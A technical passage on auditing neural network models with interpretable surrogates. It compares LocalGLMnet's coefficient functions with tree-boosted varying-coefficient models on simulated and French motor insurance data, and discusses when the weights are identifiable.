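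Deeper networks seem to be harder to imitate with ordinary decision trees. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) added hidden layers to networks on five data sets and fitted surrogates around individual cases. The fidelity of the ordinary trees levelled off or fell after two or three layers. The paper attributes this to each split testing only one input, which also caused the small insurance tree's errors.

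### Trees fitted to a local weight

To study weights directly, the auditor can calculate one input's local weight for every case and fit a tree to those values. The tree can split on any input, including the one that the weight multiplies. The auditor fits a separate tree for each input's weight, and R² on new cases measures how much of that weight's variation the tree reproduces.

We can work this out exactly for the four-region network from the previous section, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so they fill a square whose diagonals separate the four regions. The weight on x₁ is 1 in the top region, −1 in the bottom one and 0 in the other two, so its average is 0 and its variance is ½.

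The best first split is on x₂ at zero. In the upper half of the square, the weight is 1 for half the points and 0 for the rest, so the tree predicts ½. In the lower half it predicts −½. The variance of these predictions is ¼, so this split explains 50% of the weight's variance.

More splits on x₂ help, but only up to a limit. For a given x₂, the weight is non-zero when |x₁| is smaller than |x₂|, which happens with probability |x₂|, and the average weight is x₂. The variance of x₂ is ⅓ and the variance of the weight is ½, so a tree that splits only on x₂ can explain at most two thirds of the weight's variance.

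The remaining third depends on x₁, but CART would never split on x₁ first. For any value of x₁, the weights 1 and −1 are equally likely, so the average weight is zero on both sides of every threshold and the split gains nothing.

After the split at zero, the best next splits are also on x₂, at ½ in the upper half and −½ in the lower half. Together they raise the explained variance to 62.5%, while the best splits on x₁ would raise it only to about 54.5%. The tree then has four leaves and three splits, all on x₂. Splitting on x₁ becomes the better choice only at the third level.

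An auditor who stopped the tree at two levels would wrongly conclude that x₁ does not modify its own weight. The low R² indicates that something is missing, but not what. So an input's absence from a shallow tree is weak evidence that the weight does not depend on that input, especially if the tree leaves much of the variance unexplained.

Adding up many trees does not solve this if each tree has a single split. Their sum is always a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, and the best such sum here is x₂ alone, which has the same limit of two thirds. Trees with two levels can combine a condition on x₂ with one on x₁, so a sum of them can approximate the true pattern arbitrarily closely.

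Another remedy is the GUIDE algorithm, described by Mairhöfer and colleagues, which runs additional statistical tests on pairs of inputs before it chooses a split. Oblique rules would also work. Splitting on whether x₁ + x₂ is positive and whether x₁ − x₂ is positive reproduces the weight exactly with four leaves. Since the auditor has the network, they can also test it more directly. With x₂ fixed at 0.5, the weight on x₁ is 0 at x₁ = −0.8, 1 at x₁ = 0, and 0 again at x₁ = 0.8, which proves that x₁ matters regardless of the tree's splits.

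Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) combined slopes with rules in a different way in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*. They trained a network to sort newsgroup messages into four topics, multiplied each word's input value by its slope, and kept only the sign of the result. They then fitted rules to predict the network's output from these signs. The rules reached a fidelity of 0.80, measured as an F-score, which combines the share of a rule's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives that it finds. Applying the rules to a new message still requires the network, because the signs depend on its slopes.

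Their results also varied a lot with the random seed and one setting of the rule learner. The standard deviation of the score ranged from about 10% to 18% across topics. They kept the best rules from many runs. An auditor who does the same should report the spread as well as the best score, and check whether the rules from the other runs use the same inputs.

### A separate model trained on the data

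A model trained directly on the outcomes would be the same whichever network the auditor was examining, which limits what it can show about any one network. Suppose the network's weight on vehicle age decreases as the driver's age rises from 25 to 35, and the weight in a tree model trained on the claims does the same. The auditor already knew about the network's pattern from the extracted weights. The match adds a reason to believe that the pattern is in the claims and that the network did not learn it from noise.

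If the weights differ, the network may have learned noise or missed a real pattern, or the trees may be too shallow. The two models may also make the same predictions with different weights.

Fitting the same kind of model to the data and to a network's predictions can show how the two differ. Tan and colleagues took this approach with the Chicago risk scores, and Eshbaugh used it with linear models on medical insurance costs. Eshbaugh's network predicted the costs with an R² of 0.87. A linear surrogate, fitted to the network's predictions, had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network but predicted the real costs with an R² of only 0.67. A linear model fitted to the real costs reached 0.78. If the network's errors had been unrelated to the inputs, the two linear models would have been nearly the same. The gap suggests that the network made systematic errors and that the surrogate copied them.

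Kodavanti and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They used the same algorithm to evolve one group of rule sets to match a network and another to match the real diagnoses. On patients similar to the training data, the rules that imitated the network predicted the diagnoses better in seven of nine comparisons, though often by less than one percentage point. They think the network is easier to learn from because it smooths out errors in the labels. So a surrogate can be better or worse than a model trained on the data, and neither can substitute for the other in an audit.

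### Growing the coefficient functions

For a comparison of weights, the separate model should have coefficient functions that correspond to the network's. In the model of Zakrisson and Lindholm, each coefficient function is a constant plus a sum of small trees. It uses gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. The procedure has these steps:

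1. Fit an ordinary generalised linear model. Every coefficient function starts as one of its constant coefficients.
2. Take the first coefficient. For each case, calculate the partial derivative of the prediction error with respect to this coefficient, which shows how the error would change if the coefficient rose slightly.
3. Fit a small tree to these derivatives, with splits on the effect modifiers. This groups cases whose coefficient needs a similar correction.
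4. In each leaf, find the change in the coefficient that reduces the error most, and add a small fraction of it to the coefficient function.
5. Move on to the next coefficient, using the updated predictions. After the last one, return to the first.
6. Stop adding trees to a coefficient when another tree would no longer reduce the error on held-out data. The other coefficients can continue.
7. At the end, adjust the intercept so that the predictions are right on average.

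As an invented example of one step, suppose the linear model gives vehicle age a coefficient of 2 for everyone, but the right value is 3 for young drivers and 1 for older ones. Three young drivers have cars aged 2, 5 and 10 years. If everything else in the model is correct, their predicted scores are too low by 2, 5 and 10 points. For squared error with no link function, the derivative with respect to the coefficient is −2 × vehicle age × (outcome − prediction), which gives −8, −50 and −200. Three older drivers with cars of the same ages would have derivatives of 8, 50 and 200. A tree can separate the two groups with one split on the driver's age.

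In the young drivers' leaf, the best change to the coefficient is the sum of vehicle age times the shortfall, divided by the sum of the squared vehicle ages, which is 129/129 = 1. Zakrisson and Lindholm add only 1% of the change in their examples, so the coefficient for young drivers rises from 2 to 2.01. If later trees made the same split, it would reach about 2.63 after 100 rounds. Small steps make a single tree less likely to fit noise. A new car has a vehicle age of zero, so its derivative is zero and it contributes nothing to this coefficient.

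The model cycles through the coefficients mainly so that boosting can stop separately for each one. Earlier boosted models of this type, such as Zhou and Hooker's (2022), update all coefficients at once, so they cannot stop one while continuing with another. With separate stopping and enough data, a truly constant coefficient should get no trees, so the number of trees gives a rough idea of how complicated each coefficient function is.

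Starting from a linear model makes the result easier to read, because each coefficient function is a fixed number plus a correction. The auditor can see which drivers have large corrections. The procedure also allows a different list of effect modifiers for each coefficient. For example, the auditor could prevent vehicle age from modifying its own coefficient, to match a network with the same restriction.

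Zakrisson and Lindholm limit their trees to two levels. The four-region example shows why a single tree of this size can miss an effect modifier that a sum of such trees can capture. But each branch has at most two conditions, so no sum of these trees can exactly reproduce a weight that changes only when three conditions hold together. An auditor looking for a flaw that affects only a narrow group of patients may need deeper trees.

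### Reading the importance matrix

A coefficient function made of several hundred trees is explicit, but nobody can read it as a rule. One could combine the trees into a single tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a result by Vidal and Schiffer that every boosted tree model has a single tree of minimal size that behaves identically, but that tree may still be very large.

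Zakrisson and Lindholm summarise the trees in an importance matrix instead. It has a row for each coefficient function and a column for each effect modifier. To fill a cell, they take all the trees in one coefficient function and add up the reduction in error from every split on one effect modifier. They then divide each row by its total, so that it sums to one. An invented matrix for motor insurance could look like this, with the average size of each weight added on the right:

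| | Vehicle age | Driver's age | Engine power | Share of average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on vehicle age | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Weight on driver's age | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Weight on engine power | no trees | no trees | no trees | 0.50 |

The first row shows that splits on the driver's age account for three quarters of the improvement in the weight on vehicle age, and splits on vehicle age account for the rest. The column for engine power has no positive entries, so engine power does not modify any weight. The weight on engine power has no trees and is therefore constant.

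The last column shows Richman and Wüthrich's measure, the average absolute value of each coefficient, scaled so that the column sums to one. Engine power is the most important input by this measure because it has a large effect on the score, but that effect is the same for everyone. Both results are correct, because the average absolute value measures an input's importance as a predictor, while the matrix measures its importance as an effect modifier.

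A change of units also affects the two measures differently. If the auditor records vehicle age in months instead of years, its weight and the average size of that weight both shrink to a twelfth. The matrix stays the same, because the trees can make the same splits with thresholds in months.

The matrix does not show how much a weight varies. Every row sums to one, so a weight that varies between 0.99 and 1.01 gets a row that looks as substantial as the row for a weight that varies between −1 and 1. The number of trees, or a histogram of the weight, shows the difference. The matrix also does not show the direction of an effect. The 0.75 in the first row would be the same if the weight rose with the driver's age instead of falling, so if two matrices match, the weights themselves should still be plotted to compare directions.

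The last limitation is that a score can be near zero because the trees are too shallow to detect an interaction. Zakrisson and Lindholm treat a score near zero as a sign that there is no interaction, and suggest removing the effect modifier from that coefficient. They recommend combining this with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. A bootstrap protects against accidents of sampling, but it does not solve this problem, because trees that are too shallow will miss the interaction in every resample.

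An auditor can build a corresponding matrix for the network by fitting boosted trees to each of its extracted coefficients and adding up the error reductions in the same way. These trees should weight the cases as the data-trained model does. With squared error, a mistake in the coefficient on vehicle age changes the prediction in proportion to vehicle age, so the data-trained model in effect weights each case by the square of vehicle age. Without the same weighting, the two matrices could differ even if the coefficient functions were identical.

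## An experiment in which the right match was known

Nobody knows the true weight of a car's age in real insurance claims, so two models can agree about it and both be wrong. In simulated data, the weights are known because whoever writes the simulation chooses them. Richman and Wüthrich tested LocalGLMnet on simulated data, and Zakrisson and Lindholm later trained their tree model on the same data. Readers can therefore compare the coefficient functions of the network and the trees with each other and with the true weights.

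### Eight inputs with known weights

The simulation has eight inputs, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They are independent of each other, except that x₂ and x₈ have a correlation of 0.5. The expected outcome is

μ(x) = ½x₁ − ¼x₂² + ½|x₃|·sin(2x₃) + ½x₄x₅ + ⅛x₅²x₆

and the observed outcome adds random noise with a variance of 1. Neither x₇ nor x₈ appears in the formula, but x₈ is harder to dismiss because it carries information about x₂.

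Zakrisson and Lindholm write the formula as a table of true coefficient functions.

| Input | True coefficient function | Effect modifier |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½ | none |
| x₂ | −x₂/4 | x₂ |
| x₃ | ½ sin(2x₃), with the sign reversed when x₃ is negative | x₃ |
| x₄ | x₅/4 | x₅ |
| x₅ | x₄/4 | x₄ |
| x₆ | x₅²/8 | x₅ |
| x₇ | 0 | none |
| x₈ | 0 | none |

The last two terms of the formula involve two inputs each, so they can be assigned to the inputs in more than one way. The table divides ½x₄x₅ equally between x₄ and x₅, and it gives all of ⅛x₅²x₆ to x₆, although a weight of x₅x₆/8 on x₅ would produce the same term. Zakrisson and Lindholm show that the functions in the table are the best solution, apart from a few constants, if one knows in advance which inputs modify which coefficient. The two models were not given this information, and each could use all eight inputs in every coefficient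 function.

There were 200,000 observations, half for training and half for testing. The errors below are mean squared errors. The last column shows how much of the predictable variation each model captured on the test data. Predicting the average for everyone would score 0%, and using the true formula would score 100%.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Predictable variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
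| True formula | 1.002 | 0.996 | 100% |
| Average only | 1.791 | 1.792 | 0% |
| Linear model | 1.524 | 1.527 | 33% |
| Trees | 1.008 | 1.013 | 98% |
| LocalGLMnet | 1.002 | 1.005 | 99% |

Both models predict almost as well as the true formula, so large differences between their weights can't be due to one of them failing to learn the data.

### Which inputs the network could drop

A trained network rarely gives an irrelevant input a weight of exactly zero. It fits some of the noise, so the weight fluctuates around zero from case to case. The standard tests for dropping an input from a linear model don't apply, because they assume that training continued until the fit was as close as possible, and LocalGLMnet stops earlier. Richman and Wüthrich instead measure the fluctuation on an input that they know to be irrelevant:

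1. Scale all inputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add a column of random numbers that has nothing to do with the outcome or the other inputs.
3. Train the network and calculate the standard deviation of the random column's coefficient over all cases.
4. Multiply it by 3.29, the normal quantile for a significance level of 0.1%, to get a band around zero.
5. Consider dropping an input if about 99.9% of its coefficients lie inside the band.
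6. Retrain without the dropped inputs and check that the test error stays about the same.

The last step is necessary because an input with a weight of zero may still modify other weights.

In the simulation, x₇ could serve as the random column. Its coefficient had a mean of −0.0068 and a standard deviation of 0.0461, which gives a band from −0.152 to 0.152. Of the other seven inputs, only x₈ had coefficients inside the band, so the procedure correctly drops x₈ and keeps x₁ to x₆.

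The band works well for weights that are small in most cases but large in some. For example, the true weight on x₆ is x₅²/8. It lies inside the band in 73% of cases, but the other 27% are enough to keep x₆ in the model.

A small constant weight is harder to detect. Suppose an input has a true weight of 0.02 and its estimated coefficient fluctuates as much as that of x₇. About 99.8% of its coefficients would lie inside the band, which is difficult to distinguish from 99.9%. Yet a linear regression on 100,000 cases would estimate this weight with a standard error below 0.005 and detect it easily. An auditor who wants to confirm that a model ignores sex or race should therefore look at the average coefficient too, and add several random columns to see how far an average can stray from zero by chance. (The distribution of the random numbers seems to matter little. When Richman and Wüthrich added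 a uniform and a normal column to their insurance data, the standard deviations were 0.052 and 0.048.)

### The search for effect modifiers

To find out what changes each weight, Richman and Wüthrich plotted the derivatives of each coefficient βⱼ against its own predictor xⱼ, with a smooth curve through the points.

For β₁, all the derivative curves were close to zero, so the weight on x₁ is constant. For β₂, only the derivative with respect to x₂ differed from zero, and it was roughly the same everywhere, so β₂ is linear in x₂ and x₂ has a quadratic effect. β₃ responded only to x₃, with a wave-shaped derivative. The derivative of β₄ with respect to x₅ was roughly constant, as was that of β₅ with respect to x₄. These results agree with the table of true functions.

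The network seemed to differ from the table on the term ⅛x₅²x₆. The curves showed x₆ modifying β₅, the weight on x₅, but nothing modifying the weight on x₆. Richman and Wüthrich explain that the term can be assigned to either input or split between them, and that the curves for β₅ had already captured it.

But the curves for β₆ would be flat even if the network had learned β₆ = x₅²/8 exactly. The derivative with respect to x₅ is x₅/4, which is positive for half the cases and negative for the other half. When this derivative is plotted against x₆, the positive and negative values cancel at every point, so the smooth curve stays at zero. By contrast, if β₅ contains x₅x₆/8, the derivative of that term with respect to x₆ is x₅/8, which shows up as a rising line when plotted against x₅.

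The curves are good evidence that β₅ contains some of the term, but not that β₆ contains none. The network's coefficients for x₆ extended beyond the ±0.152 band, which suggests that β₆ does contain some. If β₅ had captured the whole term, the weight on x₆ should have stayed near zero, like the weight on x₇. So the network probably split the term between β₅ and β₆. An auditor could check by plotting the derivative of β₆ against x₅ instead of x₆, or by averaging the derivative's absolute value.

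### The tree model's coefficients

Zakrisson and Lindholm used their two-level trees and 1% steps, with at least ten cases per leaf, and did not tune these settings. They chose the number of trees by early stopping, for which they split the training data into two equal parts.

For each input, the table below shows its coefficient in the initial linear model, the number of trees added for it, and its share of the total average size of the weights. One can calculate the true shares from the true functions.

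| Input | Linear coefficient | Trees added | Share of average size, trees | Share of average size, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.500 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| x₂ | −0.001 | 469 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| x₃ | 0.033 | 563 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| x₄ | 0.008 | 271 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| x₅ | −0.001 | 363 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| x₆ | 0.123 | 321 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| x₇ | −0.001 | 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| x₈ | −0.001 | 220 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

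Zakrisson and Lindholm did not expect the linear coefficient of x₃ to be so small, because the true weight on x₃ averages about 0.255. The coefficient is small because a linear model estimates an average in which each case counts in proportion to the square of the predictor, and the true weight on x₃ averages 0.032 when calculated this way. This makes no difference for x₆, because the weight on x₆ depends on a different, independent input.

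### Matching the weights one by one

Both models recover the constant weight on x₁ and the zero weight on x₇, but the network's coefficients for both inputs are noisier than the tree model's. The tree model used no trees for β₁. It used 24 for β₇, which Zakrisson and Lindholm regard as overfitting, but those trees change the weight very little.

Both models also show that the weights on x₂ and x₃ each depend on their own input and little on any other. But the trees' estimates are inaccurate where x₂ or x₃ is close to zero. Zakrisson and Lindholm point out that the product of weight and input is small there, so a wrong weight barely affects the prediction. With noise of variance 1, estimating the weight on x₂ with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 cases in which x₂ is about 2, but 40,000 cases in which it is about 0.1. The weight on x₄ does not have this problem because it changes with x₅,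 and at every value of x₅ there are cases with a large x₄.

How the trees treat the intercept probably makes the problem worse for x₂. The procedure keeps the linear model's intercept, here about −0.25 (the average outcome), until all the trees are in place. Predicting correctly with that intercept requires a weight of 1/(4x₂) − x₂/4 on x₂, which has the opposite sign from the true weight whenever x₂ is between −1 and 1, as it is in most cases. This may be why the trees give x₂ a share of only 0.04 instead of 0.13, even though they predict well.

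An auditor who compares the weights of two models should therefore weight cases by the squared predictor here too, or leave out cases where the predictor is near zero. Otherwise, most of the disagreement may come from cases where the weight hardly matters.

**x₈.** The true weight on x₈ is zero, but its coefficient function received 220 trees, not many fewer than the 271 for x₄. Most of the improvement came from splits on x₂. The trees seem to use x₈ to model part of the effect of x₂². Because x₂ and x₈ tend to have the same sign, their product is a rough substitute for x₂², with a correlation of 0.63. A weight on x₈ that falls as x₂ rises therefore reproduces some of the term −¼x₂². This can happen because the algorithm takes small steps, so each tree for β₂ removes only a little of the error and leaves the rest when the algorithm gets to β₈.

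In the network, the weight on x₈ fluctuated about as much as the weight on x₇. Zakrisson and Lindholm describe the two models' weights on x₈ as similar in magnitude, but noisier in the network. The size of a weight is therefore not enough to tell noise from borrowing. The importance matrix reveals the borrowing here because it shows that the weight on x₈ depends mainly on x₂, which wouldn't be expected if the weight only fitted noise.

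The trees divided the term ½x₄x₅ almost exactly in half, as the table of true functions does, and the network also used both x₄ and x₅. This match is less impressive than it looks, because any division would predict equally well, and small alternating steps would be expected to produce an equal one when both inputs have the same distribution. There is no reason to expect equal shares with real inputs such as vehicle age and driver's age.

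The importance matrix also shows β₄ using x₄ and β₅ using x₅, although the true functions do not depend on these inputs. This is probably because the algorithm fits each tree to the derivatives of the error, which grow with the predictor. In the invented insurance example, a tree could reduce its error by separating the three young drivers by the age of their cars, even though the right weight is the same for all three. An auditor should therefore be cautious about concluding from the matrix alone that an input modifies its own weight.

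The trees assigned all of ⅛x₅²x₆ to the weight on x₆, and β₅ did not use x₆. This follows from how trees choose their splits. After the linear model has captured the average effect of x₆, (x₅² − 1)x₆/8 remains. A tree for β₆ can reduce the error immediately by separating large values of x₅² from small ones. A tree for β₅ would have to combine x₅ and x₆, and a first split on either would not reduce the error, as with a first split on x₁ in the four-region network.

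The network does not use splits, and at least part of the term appears in its β₅. So an auditor who compared the two models row by row would find that x₆ modifies the weight on x₅ in the network but not in the trees. Zakrisson and Lindholm nevertheless describe the interactions in the two models as largely the same, and conclude that having several valid sets of weights was not a material problem in this experiment. That seems fair for the predictions and most of the weights, but not for this term. Comparing the combined contribution β₄x₄ + β₅x₅ + β₆x₆ would avoid the problem, because its value is the same however the model divides the two shared terms.

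### Limits of the simulation and later work

The conditions were favourable to both models. The data had 100,000 training cases and only eight inputs, with just one correlated pair. No term involved more than two inputs. About 44% of the variation in the outcome was predictable, and every true weight changed continuously, without the sudden jumps that a planted rule or a legal age limit would produce.

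Zakrisson and Lindholm also compared their plots with those of Richman and Wüthrich only by eye, and did not calculate a score for the agreement. Since both models used the same data, one could calculate both models' weights for every test case and report an R² for each input, weighting each case by the squared predictor. Repeating this with networks trained from different random starting points would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

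Both models had learned the data correctly, which is the most important limitation for an audit. The experiment shows that a network and a tree model can arrive at similar weights when both are nearly right, but it does not test whether comparing them would reveal that a network had learned something false.

Other researchers have since used LocalGLMnet on real data, where the true weights are unknown. *Accurate and explainable mortality forecasting with the LocalGLMnet* (Perla, Richman and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to forecast death rates. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) used it to predict how many claims drivers make and how much those claims cost. Its networks were much larger than the one in the simulation, with eight hidden layers for the number of claims and five for the cost, each with 100 units. They also started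 from the coefficients of a linear model, as Zakrisson and Lindholm's trees do. Running the eight-input simulation with this starting point would show whether it makes the two kinds of model divide shared terms in the same way.

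## When different weights give the same predictions

Two models can make identical predictions with different coefficient functions, which is the main threat to any match between a network and a rule-based model. Their weights may agree only because both models use the same convention for dividing the score among inputs, and may differ even when the models give every customer the same prediction. The problem arises when a product of inputs can be assigned to either input's coefficient, and when two inputs are so closely correlated that either can replace the other. It affected only a few terms in the eight-input simulation, but it makes the comparison of weights much harder to interpret on real insurance data.

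### Moving a term from one input to another

Suppose a score contains the term βⱼ(x)·xⱼ. If every coefficient may depend on every input, Zakrisson and Lindholm point out, one can turn this term into a weight on any other input k by setting

βₖ(x) = βⱼ(x)·xⱼ / xₖ

as long as xₖ is not zero. In the invented insurance network, an eight-year-old car with a weight of 3 contributes 24 points to a 20-year-old driver's score. A weight of 24/20 = 1.2 on the driver's age contributes the same 24 points.

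Richman and Wüthrich give a similar warning about LocalGLMnet, but report that they didn't see the problem in their tests. They think the form of the model steers training away from it. This is plausible for weights that involve a division, because these become very large when xₖ is close to zero, and a network can't easily learn that. But a product of two inputs, such as the simulation's term ½x₄x₅, can be moved from one input's weight to the other's without any division. The table shows three ways to split this term between the two weights, with values for x₄ = 2 and x₅ = 3.

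| Division | Weight on x₄ | Weight on x₅ | Contribution to the score | Which input moves which weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on x₄ | x₅/2 = 1.5 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | x₅ moves the weight on x₄ |
| All on x₅ | 0 | x₄/2 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | x₄ moves the weight on x₅ |
| Equal | x₅/4 = 0.75 | x₄/4 = 0.5 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | each moves the other's weight |

The slopes are also the same in every row, 1.5 for x₄ and 1 for x₅. In the first row, x₅ has a weight of zero, but raising x₅ by 1 raises the weight on x₄ by ½. Since x₄ = 2, the score rises by 1.

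Any weights of the form a·x₅ on x₄ and (½ − a)·x₄ on x₅ would give the same predictions. With a = 1, the weight on x₅ is −x₄/2, which is negative when x₄ is positive, even though raising x₅ then raises the score. The predictions therefore don't determine a weight's size, sign or effect modifiers.

Comparing slopes avoids this problem because slopes depend only on the predictions. Here the slope for x₄ is x₅/2 and the slope for x₅ is x₄/2, so the auditor can conclude that the two inputs interact. The auditor can't conclude that one modifies the other, because the predictions depend on both in the same way.

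(Coefficient functions are not the only part of a network with this problem. Reordering the hidden units changes the stored weights but not the predictions, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds many equally valid accounts of the hidden layers of one small network.)

### Correlated inputs and stand-ins

The three versions of ½x₄x₅ are the same function written differently. With correlated inputs, even different functions can fit the same data.

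Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) built an extreme case in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*. Their synthetic data set has 6,000 items, and three of its inputs are the row number, twice the row number, and minus the row number. A weight of 2 on the first input, 1 on the second or −2 on the third gives the same prediction for every item. The slopes no longer agree, but you can't tell from the data which model is right, because the three inputs always change together.

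Real inputs are rarely this closely related, but a high correlation is enough to make different weights give nearly the same predictions. If two inputs each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, moving 0.15 of weight from one to the other changes the scores by a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.047. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the change would be 0.21. On a logarithmic scale, 0.047 is a change of about 5% in a driver's expected number of claims, which is hard to detect when most drivers have no accident in a given year. Estimating the two weights separately takes about ten times as many cases as it would without the correlation.

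A model can also use information about a variable it never receives if one of its inputs is correlated with that variable, as with the driver's age and the bonus-malus level. Adler and colleagues describe redlining, in which lenders excluded race from their decisions but used the applicant's zip code, which carries much of the same information in a segregated city.

### The French motor insurance comparison

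Zakrisson and Lindholm also trained their tree model on the real data that Richman and Wüthrich had used for LocalGLMnet. The data cover 678,008 French motor liability policies. Both models predict the number of claims on a policy, given how long it was in force, and both add up their terms on a logarithmic scale. They used the same 610,206 policies for training and 67,801 for testing. (These add up to one policy fewer than the stated total.)

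The table shows the Poisson deviance, a measure of error for counts, in hundredths. Lower is better.

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 25.213 | 25.445 |
| Linear model | 24.177 | 24.217 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 23.846 | 23.890 |
| Plain network | 23.764 | 23.873 |
| Trees with coefficient functions | 23.751 | 23.839 |
| LocalGLMnet | 23.728 | 23.945 |

The trees with coefficient functions had the lowest test error, but LocalGLMnet achieved 93% of their improvement over the average. Even the best model reduced the deviance by only about 6%, because accidents are mostly unpredictable. This makes it much easier than in the simulation for different models to fit about equally well.

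In both models, the bonus-malus level has the largest weights and is the most influential effect modifier overall. The driver's age is the second most influential modifier for most of the weights in both.

They differ on the area code, a coarse classification of where the driver lives that is highly correlated with population density. The area code has the second-largest average weight in the tree model, but Richman and Wüthrich removed it from theirs. The table below gives the tree model's results for the six ordered inputs.

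| Input | Linear coefficient | Trees added | Share of average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus-malus level | 0.41 | 59 | 0.49 |
| Area code | 0.15 | 91 | 0.18 |
| Vehicle age | −0.10 | 46 | 0.12 |
| Driver's age | 0.08 | 241 | 0.11 |
| Vehicle power | 0.07 | 33 | 0.08 |
| Population density | −0.01 | 18 | 0.01 |

The tree model starts from the linear coefficients in the second column, which already gave the area code 0.15 and density almost nothing. These coefficients alone give all six shares to within about a percentage point, so the trees contributed little to the ranking. The models' agreement on the bonus-malus level is also less impressive, since an ordinary linear model finds the same thing. Their agreement on the effect modifiers is better evidence, because a linear model has none.

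Richman and Wüthrich dropped the area code even though it failed their test for dropping an input. The test requires about 99.9% of an input's coefficients to lie inside the band around zero, and only 97.1% of the area code's did. They dropped it because density almost fully explains it. They also dropped vehicle power, at 98.1%. When they retrained the network without either input, the test deviance fell slightly, from 23.945 to 23.912, so the network could do without the area code when it had density. This doesn't show that the original network ignored the area code, because a weight that averaged 0.07 and fluctuated as much as the weights on the random columns would also lie inside the band in about 97% of cases.

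The network's weights also vary much more from policy to policy than the tree model's, most of which stay close to their linear coefficients. Zakrisson and Lindholm think this is likely because many sets of coefficient functions give similar predictions, and cite the models' similar deviances as support. They could not test this explanation because they did not have the network's predictions for individual policies. Deviance is an average, so two models can have the same deviance even if one overestimates the risk of drivers whose risk the other underestimates. If the predictions agreed for each policy, the difference in weights would have to come from how each model divides the score among the inputs; otherwise, the models would have learned different things about the drivers.

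Two other explanations also fit the published numbers. The trees may have stayed close to the linear model. With steps of 1%, 18 trees with the same split would close about 17% of a gap, and 59 trees about 45%. Or the network's weights may be noisy. Its weights on the random columns had standard deviations not much smaller than the linear coefficients of vehicle power and the driver's age. The network also had a lower training error than the trees but a higher test error, as expected if it had fitted more noise. The data and the code for the tree model are public, so someone could train several new LocalGLMnets and compare them with the trees on every policy.

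### Keeping predictors and effect modifiers apart

Without further assumptions, there is no reason to expect unique weights, because each policy has its own set of weights but only one outcome. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that estimating separate parameters from a single observation is ill-posed unless some structure, such as smoothness, sparsity or grouping, links the observations. They still consider identifiability an open problem in the field.

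The simplest remedy is to use one set of inputs as predictors and a different set as effect modifiers. At any fixed value of the effect modifiers, the coefficients are then constants and the model is an ordinary linear regression. Its solution is unique if the predictors still vary in enough independent directions. Lee, Mammen and Park (2012), in *Flexible generalized varying coefficient regression models*, give the formal condition from earlier work by Xue and Yang. If X is the list of predictors and Z the list of effect modifiers, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

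E[XXᵀ | Z = z]

must stay above some positive number for every z. This eigenvalue, λ, limits how far apart two sets of coefficients can be if their predictions are similar. If the coefficients differ by a vector d, the mean squared difference between the scores is at least λ·|d|². For two predictors with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, λ is only 0.05. The condition therefore also covers the problem of correlated predictors.

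LocalGLMnet and the tree model fail this condition because they use every input as both an effect modifier and a predictor. Fixing the effect modifiers therefore fixes the predictors too, so λ is zero when there are two or more inputs.

Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Tree Boosted Varying Coefficient Models*, tested boosted trees that give predictors and effect modifiers separate roles. The test used 1,000 generated cases with three predictors and two effect modifiers, z₁ and z₂. The true weights were 1, 3 and −5 if z₁ + z₂ was below 1, and 0, 10 and 0 otherwise. With 400 trees, the model recovered the weights on both sides of this diagonal boundary. The results were less clear when the outcome was yes or no instead of a number. Zhou and Hooker also proved that the method is consistent for squared error, meaning its estimates approach the truth as the amount of data grows.

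The weights are unique because the auditor chooses which input is the predictor and which is the effect modifier. If x₄ is the predictor and x₅ the effect modifier, the only possible weight for ½x₄x₅ is x₅/2 on x₄. With the roles reversed, it is x₄/2 on x₅. Choosing the roles is reasonable if the choice has a purpose, for example when a regulator asks how much an extra year of vehicle age costs drivers of different ages. But the auditor has to impose the same roles on both models. For a network that is already trained, this means fitting a surrogate with those roles to its predictions and checking the surrogate's fidelity.

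### Constraints for inputs with both roles

Lee and colleagues allow an input to be both a predictor and an effect modifier. In their model, each weight is a sum of functions of one input each, and no weight depends on the input it multiplies. They show that these restrictions don't make the weights unique. If the weight on x₂ contains a function of x₃ and the weight on x₃ contains a function of x₂, adding x₃ to the first weight and subtracting x₂ from the second changes the score by x₂x₃ − x₃x₂ = 0.

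They solve this with two constraints and an extra term:

1. Each function inside a coefficient must average zero. Its average goes into a constant coefficient for the predictor.
2. If both inputs have both roles, the function must also have no linear part, in the sense that its average product with its own input is zero.
3. The linear parts go into a separate term αⱼₖxⱼxₖ, which belongs to the pair of inputs.

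Under these rules, ½x₄x₅ has only one form. Both a·x₅ and (½ − a)·x₄ are linear, so they are removed from the weights and the pair gets α₄₅ = ½. The other shared term in the simulation, ⅛x₅²x₆, would also have only one form. A weight of x₅x₆/8 on x₅ is not allowed because it depends on x₅ itself, so the term has to go to x₆.

Their main theorem is close to what an auditor needs. If the model's predictions converge to the truth at a certain rate, so do its coefficient functions, which means that accurate predictions imply accurate weights within this family of models. But the theorem requires the inputs' joint distribution to be comparable to what it would be if they were independent. Roughly, any values that occur separately must also occur together reasonably often. The French data don't meet this condition, because sparsely populated places do not have the area codes of large cities and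 18-year-olds do not have the lowest bonus-malus levels. The theorem also does not apply to a network whose weights depend on combinations of inputs.

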